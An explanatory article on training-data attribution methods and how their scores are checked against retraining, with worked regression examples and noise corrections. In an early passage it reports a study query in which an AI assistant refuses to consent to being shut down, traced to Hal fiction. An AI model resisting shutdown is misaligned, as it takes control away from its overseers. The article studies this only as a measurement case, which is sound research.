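# Do training-data attribution results hold in other settings?

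## What does a training-data attribution score claim?

Training-data attribution methods estimate how much particular training examples contributed to a machine-learning model's behaviour. Researchers use these methods to look for the documents behind an odd answer, to find mislabelled data and to choose data for later models. Each method takes a training example and a model behaviour and returns a number called the attribution score.

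A model turns inputs into outputs using adjustable numbers called weights, whose values are set by training. A large language model has billions of them. The training loss measures how far the model's outputs are from the desired ones; for a language model, the loss on a text is low when the model gives a high probability to each word that actually comes next. The training procedure repeatedly takes a small batch of examples, computes the gradient of their loss (the direction in which changing the weights raises the loss fastest), and moves the weights a short step the opposite way. A training run is one execution of this procedure, starting from random weights and going through the data in random order. A number called the seed fixes those random choices, and two runs on the same data with different seeds generally produce different models. Developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints,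 during training. They often fine-tune a finished model, which means training it further on a smaller, more specialised data set.

An attribution score also needs a query, a test input with or without a set response, on which to measure the behaviour. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) used a dialogue in which an AI assistant, told that an experiment is over, refuses to consent to being shut down. They searched for the training texts that would most raise the probability of that reply. In a model with 52 billion weights, the top-scoring text was a passage of fiction in which a computer named Hal pleads with a human crew to stay. The score supports a narrower claim than that the story taught the assistant to resist shutdown, and stating that claim precisely requires a definition.

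### A contribution compares two sets of training runs

The underlying question is a counterfactual. Anthropic's *Tracing model outputs to the training data* (2023) phrases it in terms of addition: if a copy of an example joined the data set, how would the trained weights change, and with them the outputs? Most of the literature asks about removal. Write D for the training data, z for one example in it, s for the seed, θ(D, s) for the weights at the end of the run, and f for the measured quantity, such as the loss on the query's response. Then

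contribution of z = average over s of f(θ(D, s)) − average over s of f(θ(D without z, s)).

In words, the example's contribution is the average of a measurement f over many models trained with the example, minus its average over many models trained without it. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, call this difference the mean influence. When f is a loss, a positive contribution means the example made the model worse on the query. Published formulas differ in sign. *The Journey, Not the Destination* (2023) subtracts the output without the example from the output with it, as above, while Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, subtract in the opposite order. "Positive influence" can therefore mean help in one paper and harm in another.

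The definition averages over seeds because the difference between a single pair of runs reflects chance as well as the effect of the example. Mlodozeniec and colleagues treat training as drawing one model from a distribution of possible models that depends on the data set. Averaging hides changes in the spread of that distribution. In a small regression task they studied, removing one training point moved the average prediction only modestly but made predictions vary far more between runs. That point hardly matters by the definition above, but it matters a good deal to anyone who wants repeatable training.

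"Contribution" can also mean an example's effect on one particular model, which is usually what a developer with a misbehaving model wants to know. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) distinguishes between letting the seed vary and keeping it fixed. If the seed varies, part of the difference between models has nothing to do with the data, and no attribution method can predict it. If the random starting weights and the data order stay fixed, the outcome depends only on the data, and an exact answer exists in principle. That answer applies to one seed, and describing the training procedure requires averaging over many seeds.

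The setting is everything in the formula apart from z. The measured quantity f specifies the query and what is measured on it. D contains all the other examples, which may duplicate or contradict z. The function θ covers the rest. In Ilyas and Engstrom's notation, this "learning algorithm" includes every training choice besides the data, such as the architecture, the optimiser and the learning rate. Changing any part of the setting changes the two averages, so in general it also changes their difference.

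The Hal passage shows how much of this a summary can omit. The assistant in the dialogue was a fine-tuned model, but Grosse and colleagues computed influence on pretrained models, before any fine-tuning. They considered only the weights in one type of layer and could search only a fraction of the pretraining texts. Their result therefore concerns how much a text would raise the probability of one reply in a pretrained model, compared with the other texts they searched. It does not show whether the same text affected the fine-tuned assistant.

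*Concept Influence* (2026) allows f to be any differentiable function of the weights. A count of harmful answers is not directly differentiable, so a gradient-based method needs a proxy, typically the loss on one chosen answer. That loss may also reflect things other than harmfulness. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Kowal and colleagues in which the usual loss-based measure retrieved training examples tied to generic concepts in the query, while a measure built on the trait of interest found the relevant examples more directly.

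### From retraining to a formula

Computing a contribution directly requires retraining the model several times for each example of interest. The influence function uses a derivative instead of retraining. Koh and Liang (2017) brought it from statistics into modern machine learning in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*.

1. Let R(θ) be the average loss over the n training examples, and let θ̂ be the weights that minimise it. Each example has weight 1/n in this average. Give z a little extra weight ε, so that the new weights minimise R(θ) + εL(z, θ), where L(z, θ) is the loss on z. Setting ε = −1/n removes z altogether.
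2. At a minimum the slope is zero. The new weights therefore satisfy ∇R + ε∇L(z) = 0, where ∇ stands for the gradient.
3. If ε is tiny, the new weights differ from θ̂ by a small step Δ, and a straight-line approximation of the slope will do. Since ∇R is already zero at θ̂, what remains is HΔ + ε∇L(z) ≈ 0. Here H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of R, which describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction.
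4. Solving for the step gives Δ ≈ −εH⁻¹∇L(z).
5. By the chain rule, the measured quantity changes by ∇fᵀΔ. With ε = −1/n, the estimated effect of removing z is

change in f ≈ (1/n) ∇fᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z).

The contribution is this number with its sign reversed, because it subtracts the result without z from the result with z. The gradient ∇L(z) is large when the model still fits z badly. The inverse curvature H⁻¹ amplifies movement in directions where the loss on the remaining examples rises only slightly, and ∇f measures how sensitive the query is to that movement.

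Besides a loss that can be differentiated twice, the steps require three assumptions. Steps 2 and 3 require the weights to be at a minimum of the loss. Step 3 also requires the change to be small. Step 4 requires the curvature matrix to have an inverse, and Koh and Liang assume that the loss is strictly convex, shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point. The seed doesn't appear in the derivation because every run that reaches the minimum of such a loss ends at the same weights, so averaging over seeds changes nothing.

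### A regression small enough to check by hand

Fitting the model y = wx by least squares to the training points A = (1, 2), B = (2, 2) and C = (1, 1) gives the weight w = 7/6, which is the sum of the products xy divided by the sum of the squares x². Without A, w is 5/5 = 1, so removing A changes w by −1/6.

For the influence estimate, the loss on A is (w − 2)², whose slope at w = 7/6 is −5/3. The average loss has a second derivative of 4, and n is 3. The estimated change is (1/3) × (1/4) × (−5/3) = −5/36, which is slightly smaller in magnitude than the actual change of −6/36.

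Now add a query at x = 1 whose true value is 1, and let the measured quantity be the squared error. The full fit predicts 7/6 and has a squared error of 1/36. Without A the prediction is exact and the error is 0. The contribution of A is therefore +1/36, which means that A harmed this query. The same calculation for the other two examples gives this:

| Example removed | Estimated change in w | Actual change in w | Squared error on the query afterwards |
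|---|---|---|---|
| A (1, 2) | −5/36 (−0.139) | −1/6 (−0.167) | 0 |
| B (2, 2) | +1/9 (+0.111) | +1/3 (+0.333) | 1/4 |
| C (1, 1) | +1/36 (+0.028) | +1/30 (+0.033) | 1/25 |

The estimates have the right sign in every row, but they give A a larger effect than B, when B actually moves the weight twice as far. The loss is exactly quadratic and the fit is at its minimum, so the only assumption that fails is that the change is small. One example in three is a large share of the data, and B, with its larger x, has a stronger pull on the line than the others. Statisticians call this pull leverage, and for least squares it equals x² divided by the sum of all the x², which is 1/6 for A and C and 4/6 for B. Dividing each estimate by one minus the leverage gives the actual change in all three rows. *TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) starts from a correction of this kind for logistic regression.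 In a linear model with far more examples than weights, leverages are typically small and the correction hardly matters.

The formula introduces a second error when it converts the change in weight into a change in the query's squared error. The slope of the squared error at w = 7/6 is 1/3, so the formula predicts a change of 1/3 × (−5/36) = −5/108, or about −0.046. The squared error was only 0.028 to begin with, so the predicted change would make it negative, which is impossible. The estimate correctly indicates that A did harm but overstates how much.

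### Where neural networks depart from the assumptions

Neural networks routinely violate the first two assumptions. Developers seldom train to a minimum, partly to save computation and partly because stopping early guards against overfitting. The curvature usually has no proper inverse either, because a network with more weights than its data can determine has many equally good solutions, and the loss is flat along the directions that connect them. Away from a minimum, the loss may even curve downwards in some directions. The third assumption is more plausible for a single example among millions, but becomes doubtful for large groups. Koh and Liang left open how to estimate the effect of a group such as all the patients from one hospital.

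Researchers usually fix this by replacing H with the Gauss–Newton matrix, an approximation with no negative curvature for common loss functions, and adding a small constant λ along its diagonal, called damping, so that it can always be inverted. The formula then gives a result for any network. In *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) asked what that result measures.

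"If Influence Functions Are the Answer, Then What Is the Question?" splits the gap between influence estimates and actual retraining into five parts. First, retraining begins from fresh random weights, while the influence formula describes a shift from the current weights. Second, damping holds the weights near their current values. Third, a network that hasn't finished training also changes simply because it trains for longer. The fourth and fifth parts are the errors from the linear approximation and from the numerical shortcuts for the inverse Hessian. On tasks from regression to language modelling, the first three parts dominated, and the last two were at least ten times smaller for most networks. The mismatch therefore comes mostly from using the formula to predict the effect of retraining, rather than from approximation errors. The damped formula closely approximates a different quantity,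 the proximal Bregman response function. This is computed by starting from the trained weights, whether or not they are a minimum, and adjusting them to fit a training example z better or worse, with penalties for changing the model's outputs on the training data and for moving the weights.

How much this matters depends on what the user wants to know. Bae and colleagues argue that the substitute is still useful for finding influential or mislabelled examples, and that leaving out the effect of longer training is an advantage. Their account fits an early success by Koh and Liang, who reported a correlation of 0.86 between predicted and actual changes for a small image network after retraining from the existing weights, not from scratch. But a user who wants to know what would have happened if the model had never been trained on the data is asking about fresh runs, and the repaired formula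 only describes models close to one set of weights from one seed.

Mlodozeniec and colleagues prove, under assumptions that do not include a convex loss, that influence functions approximate the result of differentiating through a long enough training run. They also prove that influence functions can approximate how the whole distribution of models across runs shifts when the training data changes. This gives some reason to expect influence scores to carry information beyond a single run, but it does not establish how much they carry for a particular network with a finite amount of training.

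### The main families of methods

Gradient similarity leaves out the curvature. *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Pruthi, Liu and colleagues, 2020) introduced TracIn, which relies on the fact that one training step on z lowers the loss on the query when their two gradients point the same way. TracIn adds up the products of these gradients over saved checkpoints, though *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* (2024) notes that many users take only the last checkpoint.

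Curvature-corrected influence keeps H⁻¹ but approximates it. Grosse and colleagues scaled one version, EK-FAC, to 52 billion weights. EK-FAC treats each layer separately, builds the layer's curvature from two much smaller matrices, and then re-estimates the curvature along each of the resulting directions.

TRAK, from Park and colleagues, replaces the network with a model that is linear in its weights, compresses the gradients by random projection, and averages the scores over several trained models. It is the only gradient method described here that includes this averaging as a standard step.

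SOURCE and MAGIC differentiate through the training steps, so their scores depend on the order of the data and the choice of optimiser. SOURCE (Bae et al., 2024) approximates the derivative from a few checkpoints, whereas MAGIC computes it exactly for one fixed run.

Text-similarity methods don't use the model. BM25, a ranking formula from search engines, gives a document a high score when it shares words with the query, and rare words count for more. It serves as a baseline. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) describes the published comparisons with gradient methods as conflicting, with BM25 ahead on some benchmarks and behind on others.

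All of these return one number per training example. The numbers look alike but estimate somewhat different things. Researchers compare them by retraining on random subsets of the data and computing a rank correlation called the linear datamodeling score. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could pick whichever method supports the claim they want to make, despite negative results from the others.

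### Score transfer and effect transfer

When someone computes attribution scores in one setting and wants to use them in another, such as with a new seed or a larger model, two kinds of agreement matter. Score transfer is agreement between the scores computed in the two settings. Effect transfer is agreement between the actual effects of making the same change to the data in each. Score transfer is easy to check because it requires no retraining beyond the models already at hand, but someone who plans to delete or rewrite data needs effect transfer.

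In the regression, A's effect can differ between recipes even with no noise and no estimation. If the recipe instead minimises the sum of squared errors plus w², a common way to discourage large weights, the fit to all three examples is w = 1, and the fit without A is w = 5/6. Removing A now raises the squared error on the same query from 0 to 1/36, whereas under the first recipe it cut the error from 1/36 to 0, so A now helps the query it used to harm. Yet A raises the prediction by 1/6 under both recipes, so whether its effect transfers in this case depends entirely on whether we measure the error or the prediction.

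The composition of the data also matters. With the original recipe and a second copy of A in the data, removing one copy lowers the squared error by about 0.054, nearly twice the 0.028 that A accounted for when it was the only copy.

Scores can also differ when the effects are the same. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) points out that if TracIn follows the actual sequence of training steps, two identical copies of an example will almost certainly receive different scores, because training reaches them at different steps. The copies have the same expected influence, so the difference between their scores is noise from that run and would change in another.

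Agreement between scores can also be misleading. BM25 uses only the text, so for a given query and corpus it returns the same scores for every seed, model size and stage of training. Its scores therefore transfer perfectly across those changes, but this is no evidence about effects. In the penalised regression, the full fit predicts the query exactly, so the slope of the squared error is zero and the influence estimate for every example is zero, although removing A changes the error by 1/36. Two models that both fit a query this closely would have scores in complete agreement, whatever effects their training examples had.

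A low correlation between attribution scores from two settings can have several causes. If averaging the scores over more seeds raises the correlation, noise in the estimates caused at least part of the disagreement. Any remaining disagreement may arise because the data's effects really differ between the settings, or because the estimator's errors do. Distinguishing these two causes requires retraining in both settings, with and without the data in question.

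## How are scores checked against retraining?

### Leaving out one example

The most direct check of an attribution score is leave-one-out retraining, which means removing the example, training again, and comparing the actual change in the measured quantity with the predicted change. Koh and Liang did this for a logistic regression on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and the influence function's predictions closely matched the actual changes. Training such a model repeatedly on the same data gives the same weights, so only the missing example can change the result.

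Deng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *dattri*, tested attribution methods on 5,000 MNIST images by retraining without each image in turn (leave-one-out). Every method beat chance on a logistic regression, but none worked well on a small neural network. Several of the same methods did beat chance on neural networks when the test used models trained on random halves of the data, so the poor results were due at least partly to the leave-one-out test.

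The main problem is training noise, the differences between models trained on the same data, which even very small disturbances produce. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports that slightly changing a single starting weight made two otherwise identical networks disagree on 7.0 to 7.5% of their predictions after a short training run. In longer runs, test accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.158% when only the starting weights varied, compared with 0.160% when the data order and random image alterations varied too. Training with and without an example on the same seed therefore doesn't isolate the example's effect, because removing it is itself a small disturbance that can change the course of training.

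Averaging over many seeds isolates the effect of removing one example. Bae and colleagues call this average the expected leave-one-out score, and it equals the contribution defined in the previous section, up to sign. But the effect of one example is usually too small to detect with a handful of seeds. In *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples* (2021), K and Søgaard computed leave-one-out scores on pairs of models that differed only in starting weights, data order or batch size. The average correlations between the two sets of scores ranged from 0.004 to 0.147.

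The test is more practical with a small data set and a large budget. In *LoRIF*, Li, Le and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-2 small, a language model with 124 million weights, on a task with only 1,024 training examples. They removed 50 examples one at a time and retrained the model with 50 seeds after each removal, for a total of about 2,500 training runs. The measured effects had a rank correlation of 0.40 with scores from their own method and 0.36 with scores from LoGRA, an earlier influence method that compresses gradients.

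Another approach is to leave out many examples at a time. In *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (2021), Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues measured how much a language model's performance on a text depends on having trained on it. They judged that comparing two models that differ in one example would give too little signal, so they trained 400 models on random subsets of the data. Each model then provides evidence about every example. Rankings of the examples from separate groups of 96 models were nearly the same.

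### The linear datamodeling score

The standard check on attribution scores also uses random subsets. Park and colleagues introduced it with TRAK and called it the linear datamodeling score, or LDS. It takes five steps:

1. Draw M random subsets of the training data, usually containing half the examples each.
2. Train a model on each subset R times with different seeds, and average the measured quantity for the query over those R runs.
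3. For each subset, add up the attribution scores of the examples in it. This sum is the prediction.
4. Rank the subsets by prediction and by actual result, and compute the Spearman correlation, which is the correlation between the two sets of ranks. It is 1 if the orders match and near 0 if they are unrelated.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for many queries, reusing the same trained models, and average the correlations.

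The regression from the previous section is small enough to run this check by hand. It fitted y = wx to A = (1, 2), B = (2, 2) and C = (1, 1), and the measured quantity is the prediction at x = 1, which equals w. The estimated influence scores are +5/36 for A, −4/36 for B and −1/36 for C. Least squares involves no randomness, so one fit per subset is enough.

| Subset | Sum of scores | w after refitting |
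|---|---|---|
| A and C | +4/36 | 1.5 |
| A and B | +1/36 | 1.2 |
| B and C | −5/36 | 1.0 |

The two orders agree, so the LDS, which is a rank correlation over subsets, is a perfect 1 even though the scores wrongly rank A's effect above B's.

Random halves work better than single removals because many small effects add up. If the effects of n examples are additive and scatter around zero with a typical size δ, the results of training on random halves have a standard deviation of about δ√n/2. With 50,000 examples, that is 112 times the effect of a typical example. Bae and colleagues tried subsets of many sizes. The LDS of every method dropped sharply when the subsets lacked only one example, but the ranking of the methods generally stayed the same at other sizes.

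The check requires M × R training runs. Bae and colleagues used 100 subsets throughout, with 5 seeds for language models (500 runs) and 100 seeds for small regression networks (10,000 runs). They used as many seeds as they could because the measured LDS of most methods rose with the number of seeds. A hundred subsets is a common choice; both *Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution* (2025) and *Enhancing Training Data Attribution with Representational Optimization* (2025) describe evaluations of that size.

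### How training noise lowers the LDS

Retraining with more seeds doesn't improve the attribution scores, so the rise Bae and colleagues observed must come from the measurement. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse, 2026) works out how large this distortion is and how to remove it.

Their derivation uses the Pearson correlation, which compares values instead of ranks. It equals the covariance of predictions and results divided by the product of their standard deviations. Let σ_F² be the variance between subsets in the expected result, which is the signal, and σ_ε² the variance between seeds on the same subset, which is the noise. Averaging R independent seeds leaves a noise variance of σ_ε²/R. The noise is unrelated to the predictions, so it leaves the covariance alone, but it raises the variance of the results from σ_F²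 to σ_F² + σ_ε²/R. With λ = σ_ε²/σ_F², this gives

measured correlation = true correlation / √(1 + λ/R).

Drawing more subsets doesn't help, because the shortfall depends only on λ and R.

Vary and colleagues estimated λ on three tasks. One was CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with an image network called ResNet-9. In QNLI, the language model BERT decides whether a sentence contains the answer to a question. The third task was fine-tuning GPT-2 small on Wikipedia text from WikiText-2. They trained 12,000 models for CIFAR-10 (300 subsets with 40 seeds each) and 8,000 for each of the other two (400 subsets with 20 seeds), and have published the results for others to use. The median λ over queries was 3.43 for CIFAR-10, 0.19 for QNLI and 0.39 for WikiText-2. Putting these into the formula gives the share of the true correlation that an evaluation would show:

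| Seeds per subset | CIFAR-10 | QNLI | WikiText-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 92% | 85% |
| 5 | 77% | 98% | 96% |
| 20 | 92% | over 99% | 99% |

One likely reason for the gap between tasks is that the CIFAR-10 networks started from random weights, while the two language models started from the same pretrained weights every time.

For any one query, the factor is the same for all attribution methods, so noise alone won't change the ranking of methods tested on the same retrained models. Comparisons across data sets or papers are less reliable. A method with a true correlation of 0.5 would score 0.24 on CIFAR-10 with one seed and 0.46 on QNLI, and a reader could easily conclude that it works better on text. The noise also matters to anyone who plans to train only one model, because even a method that perfectly predicted the average result for every CIFAR-10 subset would have a correlation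 of only 0.48 with single runs.

The CIFAR-10 figure also gives a rough idea of why leave-one-out retraining fails. If effects add up as assumed above, the noise between runs is about 200 times the effect of a typical training image. Averaging the noise down to the size of that effect would take about 86,000 runs with the image and another 86,000 without it. Some images, such as near-copies of the query, will have much larger effects.

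### Correcting for the noise

The psychologist Charles Spearman proposed the correction in 1904 for correlations between imperfect measurements. It needs at least two seeds per subset. Vary and colleagues estimate σ_ε² by computing the variance between seeds within each subset and averaging it over the subsets. They then subtract σ_ε²/R from the variance of the subset averages to estimate the signal variance, and use that estimate in the correlation. For example, if two seeds per subset give a measured correlation of 0.30 and λ is 3.43, the corrected value is 0.30 × √(1 + 3.43/2), or about 0.49.

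The correction changes how best to divide a fixed number of training runs between seeds and subsets. Without it, using more seeds per subset reduces the bias but leaves fewer runs for new subsets. Even with the best split, the error bound that Vary and colleagues prove shrinks with the cube root of the number of runs, so halving it takes eight times as many. The correction improves the rate to the square root, so halving the bound takes four times as many runs. On CIFAR-10, correcting with two seeds per subset removed much of the bias that remained after plain averaging over twenty.

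The LDS uses Spearman rank correlation, so the corrected Pearson correlation, r, must be converted to a Spearman correlation. If predictions and results follow a joint normal distribution, the Spearman correlation is (6/π) arcsin(r/2). Across 220 combinations of data set, method and number of runs, the discrepancy from this formula averaged less than 0.006. The fit was worst on WikiText-2, where the results moved further from a normal distribution as the average included more seeds.

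Many published evaluations used five seeds, so comparing a new method with them requires the uncorrected five-seed correlation. To approximate it, Vary and colleagues estimate the noise-free correlation from two seeds and divide it by √(1 + λ/5). This was as accurate as running five seeds and took 2.1 to 5.2 times fewer training runs, depending on the task and method.

The evidence for the correction is slightly circular, because the reference values come from applying the same correction to a separate set of seeds. But the formula also predicts where uncorrected estimates should stop improving, and they did stop there. All three tasks use small models, and λ has to be re-estimated for each new one.

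### Averaging scores over several models

Attribution scores are also noisy. An influence estimate depends on which trained model the gradients come from, and methods such as TRAK add randomness when they compress those gradients. Researchers therefore often average scores over an ensemble of independently trained models. Bae and colleagues found that using ten models greatly increased LDS, especially for TRAK, influence functions and SOURCE. On the larger image, music and text tasks that Deng and colleagues tested, only TRAK reached an LDS clearly above zero, and it needed an ensemble to do so.

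The same arithmetic applies as for training noise. If c is the ratio of noise to signal in the scores, an ensemble of E models reaches the correlation of an infinitely large ensemble divided by √(1 + c/E). Estimating c takes only two members, since subtracting one member's predictions from the other's cancels whatever they share and leaves the noise. A small ensemble can then forecast the result of a larger one:

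forecast for E models = result for K models × √((1 + c/K)/(1 + c/E)).

With c = 1, for instance, a correlation of 0.40 from two models implies about 0.47 from ten. Vary and colleagues used two members to forecast the LDS of larger ensembles, and their forecasts were within 0.008 of the measured values on CIFAR-10 and QNLI and within 0.005 on WikiText-2. The exception was TRAK on CIFAR-10 with one model per member, where the scores varied so much that the forecast needed five members.

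A team can use the forecast to avoid training a large ensemble that would barely help, but the forecast doesn't improve the scores the team already has. A published LDS for a ten-model ensemble applies to scores averaged across those models, so someone with a single trained model should expect the lower single-model figure.

### Too few subsets

Spearman's coefficient is also biased when computed from few subsets. With M subsets, the average error is 3(τ − ρ)/(M + 1), where ρ is the true Spearman correlation and τ is Kendall's tau. Kendall's tau is another rank correlation, equal to the share of pairs of subsets that predictions and results put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. It is typically closer to zero than ρ, so the measured LDS is too low on average. For example, if predictions and results are jointly normal, a true Spearman correlation of 0.48 corresponds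 to a tau of 0.33. The measured LDS would then average 0.39 with four subsets and 0.476 with a hundred.

Averaging over thousands of queries removes much of the random error but none of this bias, which is why the bias dominated in the experiments of Vary and colleagues. They replace the usual coefficient with

((M + 1) × measured Spearman − 3 × measured tau)/(M − 2),

which a 1948 result by the statistician Wassily Hoeffding shows to be unbiased. For TRAK on CIFAR-10, 32 subsets with this correction were as accurate as 96 without it, and just four subsets gave a typical error of 3.2% relative to the value from all 300.

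That last figure depends on favourable conditions. The evaluation averaged over 2,000 queries, used 40 seeds per subset, and took its TRAK scores from an ensemble of 100. Four subsets can be enough to estimate a method's average accuracy over a benchmark, but they give almost no information about whether its scores are right for a particular query.

### Checks that avoid retraining

Even with these savings, the LDS requires dozens of full training runs, which is too expensive for the largest models. The most common substitute is the tail-patch score. In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024), Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues trained the finished model for one more step on a high-scoring example and measured how much the probability of the query's response rose. They averaged this over the top ten examples for each query. Examples chosen by their method,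 TrackStar, produced an average rise of 0.90%, or 1.90% when they used only the top example. TrackStar's examples did better than those chosen by BM25 and better than sentences known to state the fact in question.

A tail-patch score measures the effect of adding a training step on an example at the end of training, whereas a contribution compares whole runs with and without the example. An example that taught the model a fact early on may have little effect by then. Chang and colleagues found that TrackStar's examples raised the probability by 1.42% for facts the model got wrong, but only 0.69% for facts it already got right. The check also suits gradient-similarity methods especially well, because their scores estimate the effect of one extra training step.

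A method that does fairly well on the tail-patch score may still predict retraining poorly. Li and colleagues report that on GPT-2 small, LoGRA's LDS was more than five times that of plain gradient products (0.312 against 0.058). On a model with 7 billion weights, LoGRA's tail-patch score was only a third higher (0.546% against 0.411%). The comparison is loose because the models differ.

Few studies directly compare tail-patch scores with retraining. Li and colleagues computed both for GPT-2 small, which has 124 million weights, and found that they rose together across methods, except for RepSim, which compares the model's internal representations of two texts. They used only the tail-patch score for models with 7 and 70 billion weights, where retraining was infeasible. The agreement in GPT-2 small is a reason to take those results seriously, but nobody has checked whether it holds in models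 several hundred times larger.

Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, used a variant that takes one step on all the top examples together and counts any change in the response's likelihood, up or down. They checked it by removing the top 20, 50 or 100 examples and retraining a small model from scratch on literary texts. Removing the examples their own method picked raised the loss more than removing those picked by three competing methods, in line with the tail-patch results. But the check covered only four test samples. Also, on these texts, a step on randomly chosen examples changed the likelihood by 43 to 54%, compared with 51 to 62% for TrackStar's picks, so most of the change measured for TrackStar did not come from choosing the right examples.

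### What a high LDS leaves untested

Multiplying all the attribution scores by a thousand wouldn't change the LDS, because it depends on their ranking and not their size. A high LDS therefore doesn't support a claim such as "these documents raised the rate of harmful answers by two points". Even good LDS values are modest. Vary and colleagues obtained a five-seed LDS of 0.464 on WikiText-2 with an ensemble of ten EK-FAC models, close to the published figure for that set-up. Correcting for noise and squaring the correlation suggests that such scores account for roughly a quarter of the variation between subsets.

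Some of the remainder may come from examples that matter only in combination. Every LDS prediction is a sum of individual scores, and *STRIDE* (Dagli and colleagues, 2026) points out that both gradient-based and representation-based methods assume a group's effect is the sum of its members' effects. Suppose a model needs two facts to answer a question and the data contains two copies of each. By symmetry, all four examples deserve the same score, so every pair has the same total. Yet four of the six possible pairs contain both facts and the other two contain only one, and no set of individual scores can express that difference. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) accordingly describes the LDS as a measure of how useful additive scores are for prediction.

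Random subsets also rarely match the changes that users want to make to the data. If the data contain ten near-copies of a document, a random half excludes all ten about once in a thousand draws, so an evaluation with 100 subsets will probably never include that case. The fraction kept varies even less for larger groups. A random half nearly always keeps between 450 and 550 of a thousand documents from one source, so the LDS reveals little about the effect of deleting the whole source. Tests of targeted removal can also rank methods differently. In the ensemble comparison by Bae and colleagues, SOURCE did not have the best LDS on CIFAR-10, but in a separate test on the same task it was better at finding images whose removal made the model misclassify a query.

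The average over queries can also hide large differences between them. An LDS of 0.4 could mean correlations near 0.4 on every query, or 0.8 on half the queries and zero on the rest. The queries usually come from the same source as the training data, and the measured quantity is usually a loss or a classification margin. An investigator studying one unusual reply to an unusual prompt would need an LDS for that reply, which they can compute without further training if the retrained models still exist.

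An LDS evaluation trains every model with the same recipe, and a method's accuracy can depend on that recipe. Bae and colleagues found that influence functions predicted retraining better than TracIn when networks were trained to near convergence, but worse when training stopped after three passes through data with corrupted labels.

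## Do high scores pick out the data that taught a behaviour?

The linear datamodeling score tests predictions about retraining, but an investigator who reads the ten highest-scoring documents usually wants to find the documents from which the model learned the behaviour. Ordinary training corpora don't show which documents those are, so researchers create cases where the answer is known, either by taking known data out of a corpus or by inventing facts that appear nowhere else.

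### Taking a grammatical pattern out of the corpus

Sindlinger and colleagues took known data out of the training sets of small GPT-2-type language models. They were concerned that a training example might score highly because it shares some feature with the query that merely tends to occur alongside the property of interest. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Pick a property, such as a grammatical pattern, and split the corpus into sentences that contain it and sentences that don't.
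2. Train one model on the whole corpus and a second one only on the sentences without the property.
3. Give both models pairs of sentences that differ only in the property. Keep the pairs for which the full model gives the correct sentence the higher probability and the filtered model doesn't.
4. Score the training sentences for the remaining queries and count how many of the top ten contain the property. This share is the precision at ten.

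They chose four patterns that plausibly depend on particular words or on rare sentence types. Reflexive pronouns must agree with their subject ("The boy hurt himself", not "herself"). Negative polarity items such as "anymore" need a negation ("I'm not playing anymore"). "There are" accepts only some quantifiers ("There are few cars", not "There are all cars"). Wh-island effects restrict how speakers can form questions ("Which girls ran?", not "Which ran girls?"). The training sets ranged from 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens (words or pieces of words).

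The three methods differ in how they treat curvature. GradSim ignores it, TrackStar estimates it from the gradients themselves, and K-FAC is EK-FAC without the final re-estimation step. Sindlinger and colleagues ranked the training sentences by a contrast, the influence on the correct sentence minus the influence on the incorrect one. The results for the largest model were as follows, where guessing would give an accuracy of 50%:

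| Pattern | Accuracy, full data | Accuracy, filtered data | Queries kept | GradSim precision | TrackStar precision | K-FAC precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "There" quantifiers | 98.1% | 91.3% | 69 | 76.7% | 77.8% | 85.5% |
| Negative polarity | 86.0% | 54.0% | 33 | 34.5% | 45.2% | 50.9% |
| Wh-islands | 58.7% | 44.5% | 191 | 37.1% | 15.4% | 50.4% |
| Reflexives | 75.0% | 49.9% | 354 | 11.9% | 20.1% | 30.3% |

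Leaving aside BM25, which only matches words, K-FAC did best on all four patterns, but on reflexives about seven of its top ten sentences lacked the pattern. BM25 had 100% precision on reflexives, equalled K-FAC on wh-islands and did worse on the other two patterns. It scored perfectly on reflexives because the two sentences in each pair differ only in the pronoun, so the contrast amounts to a search for sentences that contain that pronoun. A method can therefore get high precision in this test by matching words, without any information about what the model learned.

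One way to separate the two is to compare precision on the queries kept in step 3 with precision on the rest. A method that finds the data that taught a behaviour should do better on the kept queries, which the model learned from the removed data. K-FAC nearly always did, but for reflexives and wh-islands, its top ten contained the pattern almost as often when the model had not learned the query from that data.

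The recovery rates also depend on how the experimenters define "learned". Other things being equal, longer sentences have lower probabilities. When Sindlinger and colleagues corrected for length in step 3, K-FAC's precision rose from 30% to 46% on reflexives and fell from 51% to 28% on negative polarity, where only eight queries remained. The ranking of the three methods didn't change.

An investigator with one odd reply rarely has a matching incorrect version whose influence scores can be subtracted. Ranking by influence on the correct sentence alone worked about as well as subtracting for "there" quantifiers and wh-islands, but not well enough for negative polarity and reflexives. The precision figures for those last two patterns therefore overstate what an investigator could expect from a single reply.

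Many of K-FAC's other top sentences contained partial evidence for the pattern. "The boy hurt his knee", for example, could help a model learn "The boy hurt himself". The filtered models give some reason to think such evidence matters. Removing the "there" quantifiers cut accuracy to 68.5% at 68 million tokens, but only to 91.3% at 5.6 billion. Sindlinger and colleagues suspect that their filter missed some sentences, but the larger model may also have learned the pattern from related ones. They cite an experiment by Misra and Mahowald in which models learned phrases such as "a beautiful five days" from related constructions after the phrases themselves had been filtered out. A top-scoring sentence that lacks the pattern may therefore still have helped teach it. Testing this would require retraining without the partial evidence as well, which Sindlinger and colleagues did not do.

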